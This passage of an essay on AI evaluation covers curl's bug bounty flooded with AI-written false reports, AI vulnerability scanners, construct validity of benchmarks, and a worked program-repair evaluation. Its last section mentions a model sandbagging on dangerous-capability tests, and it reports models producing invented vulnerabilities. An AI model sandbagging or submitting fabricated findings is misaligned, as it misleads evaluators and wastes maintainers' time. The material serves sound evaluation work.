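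The bug bounty for curl led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000. For years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 the share was below 5%. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimated that about a fifth of the reports in the first half of that year were "AI slop", machine-written accounts of problems that did not exist. He suspected that AI had also misled the people who sent many other bad reports.

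A long, well-written false report can take hours to dismiss, compared with a few minutes for a crude one. In 2025, each report occupied three or four of the seven members of curl's security team for 30 minutes to three hours. Some of them might have had only three hours a week for curl. If three people spend an hour each on every report, the team spends 20 person-hours per confirmed vulnerability when 15% of reports are real, and 60 when 5% are.

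Penalties did not deter bad reporters, because they could open new accounts. Stenberg also considered charging a fee to submit a report, which would have made bluffing cost money. He decided against it because international payments are hard to administer and a fee would deter some people with real findings. Instead, the project stopped paying rewards on 31 January 2026, as he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

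The reports kept coming, but their quality improved. By late May the project was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *26th May 2026*. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the reports were typically accurate but much too wordy. Invented vulnerabilities had practically disappeared since the spring.

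Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only after money. But AI models improved during the same months, so we can't tell from the timing how much the new policy helped. Stenberg had hoped the policy would reduce the number of reports, but it did not.

### Reports that come with a demonstration

Stenberg asks reporters to include a reproducer, a script that the maintainers can run to see the fault happen. If a report doesn't have one, the maintainers have to write it. Producing a reproducer used to be a difficult part of a reporter's work, but he says it now takes "just a prompt or two".

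A reproducer stays informative even when it takes little effort to make, because it is hard to make one work if the fault does not exist. The freelancers' letters were informative because a good one took effort, so they lost most of their value when writing one became easy.

Suppose 5% of reports describe a real vulnerability, and a convincing report is no better evidence than the convincing essay on server repair in the earlier example. A convincing report then has only a 6% chance of describing a real vulnerability. Now suppose the script works as described for 90% of the real vulnerabilities and 2% of the false ones. A successful run raises the chance from 5% to 70%.

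Someone still has to run the script. A careful maintainer will use an isolated machine, since the code comes from a stranger, and will check that the fault is in curl, not the script. The maintainer then has to decide whether the fault matters. Many reports describe behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about. Others depend on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use.

A batch of reports in November 2026 illustrates the difference between a real fault and a vulnerability. Curl had joined OSS Scanner, a free service through which Anthropic scans a project's code and sends the results without human review. The first email contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with reproducers and, in many cases, proposed fixes. The table compares the team's verdicts, from Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, with those on the bounty's first 477 reports:

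| | Vulnerability | Real bug but not a vulnerability | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty reports, 2019–2024 | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| OSS Scanner reports, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The scanner did slightly worse than the earlier reporters on confirmed vulnerabilities, but 41 of its 45 reports identified something to fix, compared with about a third of the bounty reports. The team had become stricter about what counts as a minor vulnerability, which lowers the scanner's 11%. One report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the weakness it described.

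A demonstration can also save time when the fault is serious. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the scanner reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years and supplied a complete test setup. The team confirmed it within hours. In the bounty's early years, the team typically took 36 hours to decide whether a report described a security problem.

### Real findings waiting for attention

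Even accurate reports can pile up. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, many of them through a programme called Project Glasswing. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that as of 2 November, 217 findings were marked as fixed and 4,866 more had been reported to maintainers.

The figure of 217 probably undercounts repairs. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched findings on its dashboard for the same date, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Even by the higher count, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the findings reported to them.

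Findings also queued before they were reported to maintainers. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 of the confirmed findings had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says many were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without the firms' review.

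The firms' confirmation rate was 94.2%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions this figure because the ledger also contains 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer will not fix it. By a similar standard, 91% of the scanner's reports to curl were valid, but only 11% met curl's standard for a vulnerability. The firms also gave priority to serious findings, so their rate may not apply to the candidates they have not reviewed.

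VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, also points out that the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 in two months, while the ledger grew by 4,613 entries. This could be because the findings are unimportant or because maintainers are overloaded. In the spring, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

### What the records leave out

These records show how people respond when written text stops being a reliable signal, but they are poor evidence of what a model can do. In August 2026, Stenberg wrote that security tools from Anthropic and OpenAI could find nothing more in curl. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that his company's AI system then found six vulnerabilities within days. Fort has a product to sell, but Anthropic's own scanner found the serious flaw about three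 weeks after Stenberg's post. Anyone who had judged the models' ability by the earlier lack of findings would have underrated them.

The confirmation rate of under 5% in 2025 is equally hard to interpret because it depended on which models people used, what they asked for, and whether they checked the answer before sending it. The freelancing records have a similar limit, since a letter written by a model doesn't show whether the model could have done the coding job.

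### Who pays for checking

Language models greatly reduced the effort of writing but did not reduce the effort of checking by as much. Employers on Freelancer.com seem to have considered about 17 of 63 applications per job, compared with 12 of 29 before ChatGPT, so a larger share of applications went unread. At curl, the extra work fell to the maintainers, many of them volunteers. They refused vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, and since 26 October they have required people to submit minor ones in public so that outsiders can help assess them.

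Anthropic hires security firms to do some of the checking. Projects that join Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* get their reports sooner, but their maintainers have to do the checking. Curl's maintainers agreed to this, though Stenberg has said they may reconsider if the findings remain so minor.

Proposed changes to curl's code have caused much less trouble, because about 200 automated checks run on each one before a person needs to look at it. An evaluator can likewise require a model to supply evidence that can be checked quickly, and include the checking time in the results. Suppose model A writes 50 fault reports in prose, each of which takes an hour to check, and 25 are right. Model B writes 50 reports with working demonstrations, each of which takes six minutes to check, but only 15 describe faults that matter. Model A is more accurate, but a company with one engineer on duty might reasonably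 prefer model B, because finding each useful report takes 20 minutes of checking instead of two hours.

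## Combining the designs in one evaluation

A high mark for a written repair plan may come from knowing about repairs or from writing well, and a single test can't separate the two. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with questionnaires and ratings. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods, then checking whether scores agree more when they share a trait or when they share a method.

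### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The matrix lists the correlation between every pair of tests. If the tests work as intended, scores on two tests of the same trait should correlate even when the tests use different methods. If the scores depend mostly on the method, scores on tests that share a method will correlate even when the tests are supposed to measure different traits.

In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, schoolchildren rated each other for courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the ratings for courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with the word-association scores for courtesy. The children may have given classmates they liked high ratings for everything. The word-association test was also unreliable, but the two courtesy measures could still have correlated at about 0.48.

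The matrix below is invented. It shows how the scores of 60 language models might correlate on written and hands-on tests of three skills. The figures in bold are correlations between two tests of the same skill.

| | Written: servers | Written: programs | Written: data analysis | Hands-on: servers | Hands-on: programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written: programs | 0.74 | | | | |
| Written: data analysis | 0.71 | 0.70 | | | |
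| Hands-on: servers | **0.34** | 0.22 | 0.20 | | |
| Hands-on: programs | 0.23 | **0.31** | 0.19 | 0.29 | |
| Hands-on: data analysis | 0.21 | 0.18 | **0.30** | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The bold figures are all above zero, and each is higher than the correlations between different skills tested by different methods. The written tests therefore measure the skills to some extent. But the written server test shares about 55% of its variance with the written program test (0.74²) and only 12% with the hands-on server test (0.34²). A model's written score predicts how it will do on other written tests better than it predicts whether the model can repair a server.

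This pattern suggests that the written tests measure something in common, and fluency is the obvious candidate. It could also arise if one LLM judge marked all the written answers and favored certain models. A tester could check by adding a written test on an invented topic, like Challen and Zilles's, on which a model can earn marks only by bluffing. If those marks correlate strongly with the other written scores, fluency is the likely explanation.

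*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied the same logic to 53 real models and 56 benchmarks. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the format of the answers and scoring predicted agreement better (regression coefficient 0.28) than the concept did (0.14). In a comparison of LLM-judged benchmarks with all the others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.53 and that for concept fell to about zero. The benchmarks did not cover every combination of concept and format, so the two effects are hard to separate completely.

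Sometimes the matrix shows that a test measures the wrong thing. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, but its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

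These matrices are harder to interpret when the scores come from models rather than people, because large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything, which raises every correlation. Kearns found that standard methods for extracting abilities from benchmark scores often recover little more than model size, and proposed a statistical model that separates size from ability. A simpler precaution is to compare models of similar size.

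There are also few models to compare. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built a matrix of 25 correlations from 25 models, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest was 0.53, which is compatible with a true value from about 0.17 to 0.77. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a modern version of the matrix that corrects for measurement error and adds significance tests, but demonstrates it on data from 18,047 students.

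### A review of 445 benchmarks

Designers of language-model benchmarks often don't make such comparisons. In Bean and colleagues' 2025 review of construct validity, 35% of the 445 articles compared their benchmark with others of the same kind, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

The reviewers started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose 445 and answered 21 questions about each. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the articles and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52), so the percentages are approximate.

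About 78% of the reviewed articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. More than a quarter chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain, which can make a test unrepresentative. The review gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger ones.

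Another 21% required answers in a particular structure, which can make a model look worse than it is. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) describes a model that solves a logic puzzle but loses marks because it gets a complicated answer format wrong.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability they are testing, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks, explain any reuse of old material, check whether models have already seen the answers, report uncertainty, analyse the errors, and justify the claim they draw from the score.

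The review covered conference papers up to 2024 and may have missed benchmarks that companies published themselves. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examined nine benchmarks that appear in the release reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. One had published too little to analyse. Only two of the other eight had an explicit statement of the ability they were meant to measure, and the researchers had to infer it for the rest. Seven of the eight used the share of tasks passed as a measure, often the only one. The researchers did not check how the designers had validated their tests, so the study doesn't show that any of the benchmarks is invalid.

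### A worked evaluation

Suppose a company wants to test the claim that a model can diagnose and repair faults in an unfamiliar program. A tester could combine the four designs as follows. The results in this example are invented.

Before the first run, she writes down a claim specific enough to be wrong and the rules for judging it. "This model" means the model running in a named agent program. "Unfamiliar" means private code that has never been online. "Can" means that the agent succeeds on more than half of the faults, within two hours each and without human help. She scores diagnosis and repair separately, since the agent might manage only one of them. For each, the claim is supported if the whole 95% confidence interval for the success rate is above 50% and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is undecided.

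She then plants five faults in each of 20 programs. One program charges £4 to deliver a parcel of up to 2 kg and £7 for anything heavier. She changes "up to 2 kg" to "under 2 kg", so a parcel of exactly 2 kg now costs £7. The agent receives the price list and a complaint that some customers are paying too much.

*WitnessGym* (2026) has useful rules for planting faults. The change must be small and realistic, it must not alter the tests, and a specified test must fail only because of that change. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants several faults at a time in machine-learning code, also checks which changes reduce performance. Without this check, an agent could lose marks for failing to repair a harmless change.

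The instructions need checking too. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), engineers cleaned up a coding benchmark and required its instructions to state any behavior that the hidden tests checked, but not how to program it. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on 200 suspect tasks, about two hours each, and the project discarded 89 of the tasks. At that rate, checking the tester's 100 faults would take about 200 hours.

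Before testing the agent, she runs three baselines. The first does nothing. The second is the same model with the complaint and price list but without the program's code, which measures how far it can get by guessing. The third only deletes code, which is crude but worth trying. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found that most of the repairs reported for three automatic systems were wrong. The paper's own system, Kali, could only delete code, and it produced at least as many correct repairs as any of the three.

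To score a repair, the tester installs it on a fresh copy of the program and runs hidden tests. A program that no longer runs scores zero.

She tests diagnosis with questions whose answers she can compute. Before the agent starts the repair, she asks for a bug witness, which is an input that makes the program go wrong, along with the wrong and right outputs. For the delivery program, the answer is a 2 kg parcel, which is charged £7 instead of £4. She can check this by running the faulty and original versions. She then asks which parcels would be overcharged if the company raised the limit to 3 kg and left the fault in place. An agent that has found the cause should answer that only parcels of exactly 3 kg would be, but an agent that has merely noticed the problem at 2 kg may not.

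| | Both diagnosis questions right, out of 100 | Hidden tests passed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Deleting code | 0 | 4 |
| Same model without the code | 15 | 3 |
| Agent | 74 | 68 |

The model without the code got 15 diagnoses right, perhaps because programmers often make mistakes at limits such as 2 kg. The agent got 74 right, so guessing explains little of its score. If it repaired 60 of those 74 faults, its conditional failure rate would be 14 ÷ 74, or 19%.

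### Checking the repairs and the reviewers

A bad repair can pass hidden tests. If the agent changed the limit to 2.1 kg, tests with parcels of 1, 2 and 3 kg would all pass, but the company would undercharge for a parcel of 2.05 kg. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 7.8% of the repairs that passed were wrong, and another in which 12.75% of all the repairs examined were wrong but passed.

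The tester therefore asks experts to review 40 of the agent's 68 passing repairs. She mixes in 20 repairs she knows are sound and 20 she knows are bad, all of which pass the tests, and warns the experts that some of the repairs are bad. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects the kind of material she needs, correct and incorrect repairs of the same faults. She also has to be sure that the repairs are labeled correctly. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, Shen, Zhang and Wang had language-model agents label 90 repairs by written rules. The three researchers each checked 30, and one of them decided whether to accept each proposed correction.

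Suppose the experts flag 16 of the 20 bad repairs (a sensitivity of 80%), two of the 20 sound ones (a specificity of 90%, or a false-alarm rate of 10%), and eight of the agent's 40 (20%). Some of those eight flags are probably false alarms, and the experts probably missed some bad repairs. The tester can correct for both:

share of bad repairs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

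This gives (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or about 14%. If 14% of the 68 passing repairs are bad, about 58 are sound. The calculation assumes that the agent's bad repairs are as easy to spot as the planted ones. If they are harder to spot, fewer of the 68 are sound.

Tests can also reject a valid repair, an error this example leaves out. In METR's study of merged code, maintainers reviewed 31 changes across 27 issues that had failed the automated tests. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid change on only one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could still be as high as 19%.

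Finally, the tester works out how uncertain the results are. Faults in the same program may be easy or hard for the same reasons, so 100 faults, five in each of 20 programs, provide less information than 100 faults in 100 programs. If results within a program correlate at 0.1, the 100 faults provide about as much information as 100 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.1), or 71, independent faults.

| | Estimate | 95% interval | Verdict against the 50% threshold |
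|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 74% | 64–84% | Supported |
| Repair, hidden tests only | 68% | 57–79% | Supported |
| Repair, corrected after expert review | 58% | 39–77% | Undecided |

If she had relied on the hidden tests alone, she would have accepted a claim that her evidence doesn't settle. About three-quarters of the statistical uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the expert review, so adding faults would do little to reduce it. Reviewing all 68 passing repairs and planting three times as many known repairs would narrow the interval to about 44–73%, which still includes 50%. A claim this close to the threshold would need many more reviews and more faults.

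The company can still use these results. It could let the agent diagnose faults and have an engineer approve each repair.

### What each design contributes

| Design | What good results show | How it is fooled | What carries over from education | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | Experts found no serious error in the answer | Errors hidden in hard steps; models trained on graders' marks | Planting known fakes and measuring both error rates | Low to set up, high per answer |
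| Follow-up questions | The model can answer about cases it did not prepare for | Fluent explanations; consistent false beliefs | Changing a condition; setting the marking criteria in advance | Low if a computer can check the answers, high if experts must |
| Authentic tasks | The model can do work that resembles the job | An answer that only describes the work | Matching the task to the job, but not the hope that realism prevents cheating | High to build |
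| Outcome checks | The model produced the required result | Faulty scorers, leaked answers and shortcuts | Little beyond the example of practical exams | High to build and audit, low per run |

The example evaluation uses private programs and realistic complaints as its authentic task, hidden tests as its outcome check, and experts to find what the tests miss. Follow-up questions show whether the agent understood a fault or repaired it by luck. A company with limited resources could ask fewer questions, but if it dropped the outcome check, it would have to rely on what the agent wrote.

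### When results take years

Suppose a company wants a model's advice on whether to open shops in another country. It may take years to find out whether the advice was good, and even then the result could be due to luck or to the managers who carried it out. The tester can still check parts of the advice by recalculating its figures, looking up its factual claims, and scoring its forecasts for the coming months, such as changes in rents.

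The uninformed baseline matters more when there is no final result to correct a misleading mark. The tester could have the model write pairs of reports, one from the company's real accounts and one from a different company's accounts with the names changed to match. Experts who have studied the real accounts then choose the better report in each pair without knowing which is which. If they choose the report based on the real accounts in only 55 of 100 pairs, their choices could easily be due to chance, and high marks for such reports would be poor evidence of good advice. The tester can also plant a serious mistake in a report, such as counting a loan as income, and record how many experts catch it.

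Adding a second LLM judge would be a weak check, because both judges may make the same error. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that LLM-judged scores can agree because they share a scoring method. Campbell and Fiske recommended using methods that are as independent as possible. For strategy advice, these might be having experts choose blind and scoring short-term forecasts for accuracy.

Even if the model does well on both, the tester should make a narrower claim than she could for the program repairs. She could say that its advice uses the company's data correctly and that its short-term forecasts are accurate. To claim that companies do better by following the advice, she would need a slow and expensive trial that compares companies with and without it.

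### When a low score is the worrying error

A test that underrates a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's servers, could lead a developer to use weak safeguards. The tester therefore has to try hard to make the model succeed before concluding that it can't.

She gives the model the documentation and tools it might need, tries several prompts, and lets it correct answers that fail only because of their format. She runs a scripted solution to each task to show that it is possible. She also includes easier tasks that the model has already done elsewhere. If it fails those, the test may be faulty or the model may be sandbagging. The experts should spend more of their time on failed attempts, looking for missing permissions, refusals and near misses.

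The number of attempts also matters. If the model fails all 60 attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 5%. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts at that rate would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which repeated trials showed that models could do some tasks but were unlikely to succeed on any one attempt. A buyer who needs reliable repairs would care about the average result, while a developer worried about attacks would care whether the model ever succeeds.

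The two would also use different ends of the confidence interval. If the corrected estimate in the worked example were for a dangerous ability, the developer should plan for a success rate as high as 77%. A buyer who wanted to leave the same agent in charge of repairs should plan for one as low as 39%.
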